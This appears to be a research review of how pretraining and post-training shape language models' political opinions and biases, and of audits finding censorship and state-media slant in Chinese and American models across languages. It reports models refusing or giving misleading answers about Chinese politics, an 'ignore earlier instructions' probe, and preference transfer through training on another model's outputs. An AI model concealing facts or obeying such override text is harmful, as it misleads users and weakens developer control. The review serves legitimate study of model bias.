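Comparing commercial chatbots can't show whether opinions come from pretraining or later training, because developers differ in both. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the two by training each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets. Tulu 2, the usual choice for OLMo, consists mostly of conversations, while Flan, the usual choice for T5, collects more than a thousand language tasks. The researchers trained each combination with three random seeds, which gave 12 models.

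Let B(m, d) be the score of pretrained model m after training on dataset d. The crossed design allows a separate estimate for each stage:

Pretraining effect = ½ [B(OLMo, Tulu) − B(T5, Tulu)] + ½ [B(OLMo, Flan) − B(T5, Flan)]

Instruction effect = ½ [B(OLMo, Tulu) − B(OLMo, Flan)] + ½ [B(T5, Tulu) − B(T5, Flan)]

Without the swap, researchers would have only B(OLMo, Tulu) and B(T5, Flan), and the difference between those two mixes both effects.

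Itzhak and colleagues scored each model on 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. In a test of anchoring, for example, one prompt asks the model what level of allocation it would choose. Another asks the same question, but first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. If the model gives higher figures in response to the second prompt, it has an anchoring bias. The researchers scaled the difference for each bias to between −1 and 1, which gave every model a list of 32 scores, and then measured how far apart the lists were.

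They then grouped the models by pretrained model, and again by instruction dataset, and checked which grouping put similar models together. One measure they used is the silhouette score. For a single model it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the models in its own group and b its average distance to those in the other group. A score of 1 would mean tight, well-separated groups, and 0 means that the grouping tells you nothing.

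| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Distance within groups | Distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction dataset | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Pretraining clearly has a larger effect than instruction data, but both effects are small. Two models with different pretraining were only 12% further apart than two with the same pretraining, and the corresponding difference for instruction data was 4%. The silhouette score of 0.104 is also much closer to 0 than to 1, so most of the variation follows neither pretraining nor instruction data. When the researchers used 200 separate scenarios per bias instead of one average, both groupings still scored better than chance (0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data).

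For example, with their usual instruction data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored +0.50 on a test of the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is. After swapping the instruction data, most of the OLMo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models still had positive ones.

Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned their models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and could therefore bias the results towards pretraining. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. To check whether their results depended on this setup, they looked at versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned on Tulu 2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. These models also grouped by pretraining.

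A bigger problem is that OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in their corpora, so the effect attributed to "pretraining" includes more than the effect of the text. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different corpora but rejected this as too expensive. The results on anchoring also may not apply to political opinions, because developers train chatbots on how to handle politics but don't write instruction data to change how prone a model is to anchoring.

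Two earlier results suggest the same conclusion. Stereotyped preferences formed early in pretraining and changed little afterwards, and the effects of text about AI persisted after models received identical post-training. Both results have a similar limitation, though, because the post-training had little to do with the subject being tested.

### Instruction data that takes a side

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, reached a different conclusion by studying political questions. They trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on two popular instruction datasets, WildChat (real conversations between users and GPT-3.5) and Alpaca (synthetic tasks with answers). At intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and GPT-4o labelled the answers as supportive, opposed or neutral.

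On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, and the share was near its peak after only 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca raised the share of neutral answers by 1 point and the share of supportive answers by 15. The Qwen models' answers shifted in the same directions. GPT-4o labelled 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples as supportive, so in each case the answers came to resemble the training data, although neither dataset was meant to teach opinions.

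Later preference alignment usually changed the answers less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected responses in two standard datasets mostly take the same side and differ in tone or length. They call the change minimal, which seems to understate it, because one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. Another common method changed the answers a good deal when they used it with 9,453 pairs they had built, in which the two responses took opposite sides.

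The most extreme result comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They collected 200 US survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans choose different answers, and wrote 25 variants of each question they used for training. Then they made 11 training sets in which the Democratic answer appeared between 0% and 100% of the time, and scored each resulting model by

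Agreement = n(Dem) / [n(Dem) + n(Rep)]

where n(Dem) and n(Rep) count the answers that match each party's majority. Eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B, all with identical pretraining, ended up with scores from 0.00 to 0.99.

Those scores are for questions whose variants were in the training data. On other questions, the scores moved in the same direction but less, and they levelled off once either party supplied more than about 70% of the answers. This smaller shift suggests that the models picked up some of a party's general outlook.

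On the questions covered in training, the models also exaggerated the majority in their data. They did this both in the probabilities they assigned and in their top answers, and the result held with other random seeds. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores came close to the actual mix.

Models with similar questionnaire scores could still differ in how easily an instruction changed their answers. Liu and colleagues told some models to ignore earlier instructions and pick the other party's answer. Models that had leaned Democratic since their first round of post-training switched on 14% of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer. Models that were balanced after that round and came to lean Democratic only later switched on 39%.

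I think these results contradict the crossed experiment less than the papers' titles suggest. Itzhak and colleagues used general instruction data and tested habits that the data didn't address, while Liu and colleagues used data that answered the test questions. A reasonable guess is that post-training determines the opinions it covers and pretraining influences the rest. But neither *Value Drifts* nor the survey experiment varied the pretraining text, so they don't show how much a different corpus would have mattered.

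Work on moral values fits this guess. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looked inside seven base models and found that all of them already represented human categories of moral language. Post-training adjusted these representations in ways that varied by model family. However, this is weak evidence that base models already hold moral opinions, because a model can recognise an appeal to loyalty without favouring loyalty. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning made Llama more willing to put personal preferences ahead of cultural norms, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the norms.

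### The politics of open corpora

Another approach is to measure the political leaning of the training text itself. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did this for Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose corpora don't overlap. They sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each dataset and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

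| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3 pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3 midtraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2 pretraining) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia pretraining) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 instruction data | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

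Most documents have no political leaning, but in every dataset, most of those that do lean left. The post-training data contains less political content, but a larger share of it leans left. The classifier may understate the imbalance, because on a test set of news articles it identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

As a check, Ceron and colleagues matched documents to 94 news outlets and found that left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the matched documents in three of the corpora. This is weaker support than it looks because they had classed 74 of the 94 outlets as left-leaning and counted only documents that their classifier had already marked as left or right.

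For a finer measure, they had another model judge whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, and calculated a stance score for each policy:

Stance = (support − oppose) / (support + oppose)

In the RefinedWeb sample, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it. The score is (839 − 217) / (839 + 217), or 0.59. A score of 1 would mean that every document with a position was in favour, and −1 that every one was against. The published counts give these scores for two of the corpora:

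| Policy | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society (civil and minority rights) | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Larger welfare state | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | −0.49 | −0.47 |

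They scored the models on the same policies using 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They phrased each statement in six ways, paired each wording with 12 different instructions, and sampled 30 answers for each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. They then correlated each model's eight scores with those of its training data.

Across eight policies, the correlation between a model's stances and those in its training data was 0.92 for Olmo 3's base model and Dolma 3, 0.96 for the instruction-tuned version and its instruction data, and 0.88 for Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb. The average over seven such pairs was 0.88. Pythia's correlation with The Pile was the weakest, at 0.66, which is below the threshold of about 0.71 for statistical significance with only eight policies. Its 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.93. Pythia gave many invalid answers, which probably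 explains part of the weak correlation. It also slightly favoured restrictive migration policy, which documents in The Pile slightly oppose.

Olmo 3's base model took the same sides as its post-trained versions, only less strongly. This is evidence against the idea that base models are neutral, and Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining already aligns a model's answers with its data. But we can't tell from Olmo 3 which stage matters more, because its pretraining, instruction and preference data all lean the same way. The finished model would probably have taken these sides whichever stage was responsible.

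### Matching a corpus the model never used

A correlation of 0.88 does not establish that the corpus determines the opinions, because each correlation is calculated across eight policies within a single model. It is high if the model's answers favor environmental protection over free markets and the text of its corpus does too. The four pretraining corpora are also too similar in the opinions they express to show whether a different corpus would have produced a model with different opinions. The average correlation between them is 0.96, and between RefinedWeb and The Pile it is 0.997.

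There is a simple way to see what follows from this. If M is a model and A and B are two corpora, the correlation between M and B has to lie within these limits:

r(M, B) = r(M, A) × r(A, B) ± √[(1 − r(M, A)²)(1 − r(A, B)²)]

For Falcon 2, RefinedWeb and The Pile, that is 0.88 × 0.997 ± 0.04, or between 0.84 and 0.91. Falcon 2 must therefore match The Pile about as well as it matches RefinedWeb, even though its developers didn't train it on The Pile. The high correlations show that models resemble the kind of text they train on, but not that differences between corpora made any two models differ.

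This resemblance could have other causes. Many people favour protecting the environment, so a model might agree with such statements because of its post-training or because the statements sound agreeable. Language models also labelled the documents, and if their labels for ambiguous text reflected their own biases, the corpora would look more like the models than they are. Ceron and colleagues describe the correlations as associative, not causal.

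The text in RefinedWeb and The Pile differs significantly from the text in the two Olmo 3 corpora in how strongly it opposes free-market policies and supports an open foreign policy. If the models differed on exactly these policies, and in the same order as their corpora, that would be better evidence that their opinions come from pretraining. It would still be weak evidence, because there are only three model families and they also differ in size, age and training method.

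Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, ran into the same difficulty with 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. They asked eight models, 30 times per case, whether they agreed with the ruling. They also searched five open corpora for documents about the cases and had Llama 3 70B rate each document's support for the ruling from 1 to 5. They took the American public's views from surveys.

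The answers of two versions of OLMo correlated with the views in Dolma, their training corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63, and significantly less with the public's views. These correlations cover 32 cases, which makes them more reliable than correlations over eight policies. But the answers of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with the corpora, and those of T0 correlated significantly only with public opinion. Llama 3 70B's answers correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a stand-in for its unpublished training corpus, and at 0.48 with the views of Democratic voters, a difference that could be due to chance.

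But all the models except BLOOMZ and T0 correlated significantly with Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR, another web corpus. These models include GPT-4o and Gemma, whose training data is secret, and OLMo, which trained on only one of the three. Xu and colleagues found that the three corpora closely resemble one another. No one could have worked out from the correlations alone which model trained on which corpus.

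They found no significant correlation with OLMo's post-training data. This is weak evidence in the dispute, because the instruction data had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the preference data for only 10.

### Do separately built models make the same mistakes?

If web corpora all lean much the same way, models from competing companies should often agree, and many studies report that they do. However, some of this agreement is an artefact of how researchers measure it.

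*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. They often did, especially when they shared a developer or an architecture or were similar in size. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Web text alone seems unlikely to produce a match that close.

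More accurate models also had more errors in common. Good models may converge on the same misconceptions. But tests contain mistakes, and where the official answer is wrong, two good models will both give the right one and be marked as making the same error.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined which questions 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was another artefact, caused by a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question, and it depended on one small model. What remained after correcting for this was only marginally significant.

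Forecasts seem to offer a cleaner test, since nobody knows the answers in advance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. An error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. Both models' errors contain the same outcome, and this alone pushes the correlation up. Suppose that half the events happen, so the outcome has a variance of 0.25, and that two models produce random forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.25:

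Correlation = Var(outcome) / [Var(outcome) + Var(forecast)] = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.80

Two forecasters with nothing in common would fall inside the reported range. A better measure of shared thinking would be the correlation between the forecasts themselves, after controlling for the outcomes.

The best-known case of different models giving similar answers is open-ended writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave 42 models the same creative prompts and found similar answers across model families, including the metaphor that time is a river. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared 23 models with human writers in several languages and found that answers from different model families resembled each other more than different people's answers did, especially for Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

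Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the first of these studies in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The original study had used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline for similarity, but any two answers to the same prompt will be more alike than answers to unrelated ones. They found that much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same question, though some remained after they accounted for this. They also rejected the claim that the metaphors about time fall into just two clusters. The comparison with human writers is less open to the first criticism because people and models answered the same prompts.

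There is also evidence that models disagree on values. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave models from most major developers a standard questionnaire about moral priorities such as fairness, loyalty and authority. The models' answers differed from one another and from those of the American public, and the differences grew with the models' capabilities. So models that make more of the same factual errors as they improve don't necessarily come to share values.

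### Shared web text or copied answers

There are two main explanations for the real agreement between models. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) attributes it partly to overlapping web corpora, especially those derived from Common Crawl, and to similar architectures and fine-tuning. The other explanation is that developers train their models on the outputs of other models. Rozado suggested in 2024 that ChatGPT's left-wing leaning might have spread this way, but thought it would be surprising if all 24 chatbots had been trained on enough ChatGPT text for that to happen.

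*Value Drifts* reports that Llama and Qwen models, which had different pretraining, both became more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat. The answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral answers, so both families copied the habit from a third model. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites several studies in which models trained on another model's text inherited its lack of variety and became even less varied.

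A model can pick up another model's political preferences from text that isn't about politics. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of models to hold opposite preferences and had each model answer 5,000 questions from tests of common sense, academic subjects or school mathematics. They then trained smaller models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families on the answers. In every combination, the small models leaned towards the preferences of the model that had supplied the answers. The academic test includes some questions on law and morality, but the mathematics problems had the same effect without any such questions. However, Liu and colleagues had deliberately given the supplying models strong preferences, so a typical chatbot's answers would presumably pass on less.

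If language models agree because they learned from similar web text, their base models should already agree, whereas if they agree because of copied answers in post-training, the agreement should appear only afterwards. On policy questions, the evidence favours web text. The Pile dates from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and its political profile is almost identical to RefinedWeb's. The base models of Falcon 2 and Olmo 3 also take mostly the same sides, despite having separate corpora. Copying seems to better explain shared manners, such as neutral answers and favourite phrases, which differ more between base models and chatbots.

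It is getting harder to test whether a model's opinions come from pretraining or from later training, because a model can now copy another model's opinions during pretraining too. To separate the two causes, researchers would need older corpora and example conversations written by people.

The crossed design would also work for political opinions if the corpora differed enough. The four that Ceron and colleagues examined do not, but researchers could make one that does. In RefinedWeb, including each right-leaning document 2.27 times on average would equalize the number of left- and right-leaning documents and make the corpus less than 2% larger. Researchers could then pretrain five models on the original corpus and five on the balanced one, and give copies of each model two kinds of post-training. This would take 10 pretraining runs and 20 rounds of post-training, which is affordable with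 small models, and would directly measure how much of a change in the corpus remains in the finished assistant's answers.

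## Comparing deployed models across countries and languages

Audits of finished products make two main kinds of comparison. In one, researchers ask models from different countries the same question in the same language. In the other, they ask a single model the same question in two languages. If F(m, l) is a score for model m's answers in language l, such as the share that are refusals or the share that favour a government, the two designs measure

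Origin gap = F(Chinese model, l) − F(American model, l)

Language gap = F(m, Chinese) − F(m, English)

The origin gap compares two models' answers to the same question in the same words, but the models differ in corpus, size, post-training and the laws that bind their developers. The language gap removes those differences because it compares answers from the same model in two languages. But changing the language also changes which part of the corpus the model draws on most and which post-training examples are most relevant, and translation may change the question's tone.

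### 145 questions about Chinese politics

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of models by country of origin. Pan and Xu used 145 questions, each asking for a description of a person, event, law or organisation. They drew the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They asked nine models each question in up to 100 separate conversations.

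Pan and Xu counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". They counted it as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. The table gives the results for questions in Chinese, using the least random setting they tried for each model.

| Model | Developed in | Refusals | Characters per answer, without refusals | Completely inaccurate |
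|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60.2% | 337 | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36.5% | 425 | 22.6% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 31.7% | 246 | 17.7% |
| ChatGLM | China | 9.9% | 447 | 8.6% |
| Llama 2 uncensored | US | 2.8% | 328 | not scored |
| GPT-4 | US | 2.4% | 382 | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 | US | 1.3% | 318 | not scored |
| GPT-3.5 | US | 0.0% | 513 | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o | US | 0.0% | 965 | 8.0% |

Every Chinese model refused more often than every American one. BaiChuan refused questions about democratic movements and ethnic issues most often, and rarely refused questions about China's leaders and policies. The other Chinese models followed a similar pattern.

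The other two measures, answer length and inaccuracy, are less convincing. Pan and Xu report that Chinese models gave shorter answers even with refusals excluded, averaging 364 characters against 501 for the American models. But GPT-4o accounts for most of that difference. Without it, the American average is 385, and both ChatGLM and DeepSeek gave longer answers than Llama 2 or GPT-4. Only DeepSeek and Ernie Bot had high rates of inaccuracy.

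There are enough questions to measure each model's refusal rate well, but only nine models, from six families, four of which are Chinese. If origin made no difference, the four Chinese families would still have the four highest refusal rates by chance one time in 15.

Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question, and others left out the sensitive part. Asked about internet censorship, one model wrote that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Models that Rathi and Radford trained without medical text similarly invented facts about medicine. A lack of training text about Liu could therefore explain the answer, even if no one instructed the model to conceal who he was.

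### Whether training text could cause the refusals

Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese models refuse because they learned from a censored web. If so, they reasoned, the models should refuse more in Chinese than in English. The models did, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu conclude that training data can't account for the whole gap between Chinese and American models and that government regulation may be an important cause.

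The argument assumes that what a model learns from Chinese text has little effect on its English answers. Suppose censored Chinese text raises a model's refusal rate in Chinese by d points, and a fraction k of that effect carries over to English. Then

Language gap = d − kd = d(1 − k)

If the language gap is 5 points and there is no carry-over (k = 0), the text accounts for 5 points of refusals. If k is 0.8, the same gap is compatible with an effect of 25 points. The gap is therefore only a minimum estimate of the text's effect. Scripted Chinese news made Llama 2's English answers somewhat more favourable to China, but much less than its Chinese answers, which suggests that k was well below 1 for that model. Nobody has measured k for BaiChuan or DeepSeek.

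Regulation can also affect a model through its training data. China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require developers to uphold "core socialist values" and to use lawful training data. During a government campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for crawling the web. If a developer filters its Chinese and English training data by the same rules, the model may behave similarly in both languages even though the data is the cause.

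Pan and Xu's other check has a similar weakness. On 30 less sensitive questions, about subjects such as Xi Jinping, the 1911 Revolution and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the refusal rates of Chinese and American models differed much less. Answer lengths were also similar, except for GPT-4o's. This is good evidence that the Chinese models weren't simply less capable. But Pan and Xu confirmed that each topic was less sensitive by checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, had information about it. The topics are therefore well covered in censored text, so if refusals came from gaps in the training data, we would also expect fewer of them on these questions.

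A better reason to doubt that the text caused the refusals is that ordinary web pages contain few examples of an AI assistant saying it can't discuss a subject, whereas a developer can easily train a model to say so. Rathi and Radford's filtered models didn't decline medical questions until the researchers trained them to. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which almost certainly learned from a good deal of Chinese web text, hardly ever refused Pan and Xu's questions. Post-training, or a filter around the model, is the more likely cause.

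The timing of the models' releases is also weak evidence that regulation explains the refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model based on a version released before the 2023 rules, refused far less than the others, but Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins could also explain this.

Pan and Xu used the developers' programming interfaces, so their figures may differ from what users of the chat websites see. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) records a case in which Qwen's model gave a full answer naming Xi Jinping as China's leader. The website sent that answer to the user's computer but displayed only a content warning.

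### State phrases in web text and commercial models

American developers don't have to follow China's AI rules, so their models offer a cleaner test of whether the Chinese state can influence answers through text alone. In addition to the experiment with scripted news described earlier, Waight and colleagues looked for state media in training data and compared commercial models' answers in different languages.

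They started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: about 531,000 scripted newspaper articles and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX for pages that shared many five-word sequences with these articles. Of 189 million pages, 1.64% matched. The rate ranged from 3.3% to 24% for pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions, but was close to the overall rate for pages about football or the weather.

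Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the matching text in place. Two research assistants examined pairs just above the threshold; one judged that 86% involved copying, and the other 95%. The crawler had collected items on different subjects from many of the web pages, so a matching page reuses state wording but may not be propaganda as a whole.

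Waight and colleagues report that the 1.64% amounts to 41 times as many pages as the Chinese Wikipedia site supplied. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026), an article by the same researchers in Good Authority, repeats the figure. The comparison is uneven because it counts copies of state text anywhere on the web but Wikipedia text only on its own site. In a fairer comparison, the researchers searched for copied text from both sources, and state media still matched 12 times as many pages as Wikipedia.

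The training data of commercial models, unlike CulturaX, is not public. To test whether those models were trained on similar text, Waight and colleagues took 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending. GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases, depending on the model, and at least as many of these as of the other phrases.

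Official language is formulaic, so a model might complete such a phrase without having memorised it. Waight and colleagues estimated how predictable the phrases were and found that the state phrases were less predictable than the others, so memorisation is the better explanation. Memorisation shows that the models were trained on text containing these phrases, but not how much of it they were trained on or whether it affected the opinions they express.

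### The same model in English and Chinese

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in English and Chinese. They translated each answer into the other language so that nine research assistants could compare both answers in the same language without knowing which prompt had produced each one. Some pairs appeared in English and others in Chinese, which helps cancel out any preference for original over translated writing.

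On 70 questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time on average. With that many questions, the 95% interval is at most about ±10 points. On 191 questions about other subjects, they judged it more favourable 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance. If GPT-3.5 were just more polite in Chinese, they should have favoured the Chinese answers more often on these questions too.

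The researchers then used language models to judge answers to a larger set of 828 questions about leaders, institutions and political systems in six countries. Answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The percentages were higher for the two larger models, but those models also differ from the smaller ones in ways other than size.

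Answers about the United States and Britain were not clearly more favourable in either language. For Russia and North Korea, the answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable 53.5% to 77.8% of the time. This is consistent with the influence of state media that covers both governments favourably, but also with a Chinese public that likes Russia better than the English-speaking public does, whatever the reason.

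Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison with questions that people had actually asked, since researchers' questions can be blunter. They used 822 Chinese prompts from WildChat and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Every commercial model was again more favourable to Xi and the Party in Chinese. In a sample of political prompts from WildChat, half asked for text such as a school essay, and only 30% asked for information or an opinion. Slanted answers may therefore also reach people who read essays that others wrote with ChatGPT.

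### Newer models

The original audits used models from 2023 and 2024, which were out of date by the time the paper appeared. Waight and colleagues therefore repeated the audits on nine models that were new when the paper was published in 2026: GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and 4.3, and DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro. *Model Audit* (2026), part of the paper's companion website, gives the results for the same 828 questions, now with six judges from several developers. Every model was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Messing, one of the researchers, adds that the newer models completed state phrases at substantially higher rates than the older ones.

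DeepSeek V4 Pro had a small language gap. The judges preferred its Chinese answers about China only 59% of the time, because its English answers already praised China's political system, calling it a "whole-process people's democracy", the government's own term. A comparison between languages can therefore make a strongly slanted model look almost neutral.

*Cross-Model Audit* (2026), another part of the website, deals with this by comparing models as well as languages. It treats each model in each language as a player in a tournament and estimates a strength s for each one:

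P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

Here model i beats model j when a judge finds i's answer more favourable to the country in question. On China, DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of beating an average model were about 40 to 1, which means it would win about 98% of such comparisons. In an earlier comparison in the paper, DeepSeek-R1's answers were also more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99% of the questions, in both languages.

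The new audits exclude any question that the model refused in either language, whereas the original audits sent refusals to the judge. This matters most for models that refuse often, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro (23.8% of the questions) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (22.5%). Excluding refusals gives a cleaner measure of how favourable the remaining answers are, but it also removes the behaviour that Pan and Xu counted as censorship. If DeepSeek refuses the questions that are hardest to answer favourably, its remaining answers do not represent how it would answer the full set.

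### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media affects models through their training text, the effect should also appear outside China. Waight and colleagues looked for countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, because the country's own media would then supply much of the text in that language. They found 37 that they could test, including Turkmenistan and Norway. They asked GPT and Claude models about 134 questions on each country's leaders, institutions and political system, both in the country's language and in English. They then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

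In countries with less press freedom, the models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. In the freest countries, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English or slightly less so. The pattern mostly held when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese. The trend did not appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same national languages, so those languages don't make the models more favourable to every government.

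For newer models, Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and the share of more favourable answers in the national language across 38 countries, presumably the original 37 and China. The 95% interval would be about −0.94 to −0.80 if the countries were independent cases, but they aren't fully independent. Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan share a Soviet past, and the Nordic countries resemble one another in many ways besides their free press.

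A correlation this strong is unlikely to be chance, but other national differences could explain it. Countries with little press freedom are often poorer and have less text online. When a language has few independent websites, government pages may make up a large share of its text even without censorship. Waight and colleagues found signs of a similar effect in a harmless case, national vaccine schedules, and concluded that institutions other than state media can influence models' answers. Press freedom and the amount of text probably both matter, since the researchers expect state influence to be strongest in languages that make up little of the training data.

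Refusals are a problem here too, because the models' results come from different sets of questions. *Cross-National Audit* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions in the new version of this test, while GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. Good Authority shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5 alone, so excluding refusals is unlikely to have created the pattern.

### Simplified and traditional Chinese

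English and Chinese differ in so many ways that translating a question could by itself change the answer. *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs* (Ahmed and Knockel, 2024) proposes comparing two scripts of Chinese instead. People in mainland China write simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly write traditional ones. Researchers can convert a question from one script to the other without changing its wording.

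In a small exploratory test, answers to prompts in simplified Chinese often left out human rights and territorial disputes, while answers to prompts in traditional Chinese were more critical of the Chinese government. Ahmed and Knockel also searched Common Crawl for 326 websites that follow China's censorship rules and found pages from 325 of them. Models have therefore probably been trained on censored text, but finding at least one page from a site doesn't show how much of the crawl comes from it.

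A larger study followed, *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025). According to a summary by Lantern, a project that helps people get around internet censorship, the study tested seven models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and each gave blander or more censored answers to prompts in simplified Chinese on at least one of four kinds of measure. This is weak evidence about any single model, because four independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one positive result by chance 19% of the time. All seven models would be very unlikely to show a positive result by chance.

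One measure is a classifier that the researchers trained to distinguish articles in Baidu's online encyclopedia, which follows the censorship rules, from articles in Chinese Wikipedia. It was 91% accurate on news articles, but those came from Chinese state media and the *New York Times*, which differ in style as well as in what they may print. Mainland and Taiwanese writers also use different words for many ordinary things, and converting the characters doesn't remove those differences. The classifier may therefore label some answers as similar to Baidu's because of their mainland style, even though they leave nothing out.

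The comparison between scripts avoids most of the translation problem, but it can't separate censorship from public opinion. Many people in Taiwan would write critically about Beijing even if nobody censored the mainland web. The comparison may also miss some of the state's influence if state text affects answers in both scripts. In the experiment with Llama 2, training on scripted news in simplified characters affected answers in traditional characters more than those in any other script except simplified.

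### Language against origin

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) is the only study here that tests every combination of language and model origin. Lim and Röttger took 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news, and had four models write letters, reports, stories and other texts about them in English and Chinese. The models were GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 from the United States, and DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3 from China. Each received 36,000 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated each text on a scale from entirely supportive to entirely critical.

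For each issue, Lim and Röttger measured how far apart two sets of ratings were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ), with mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

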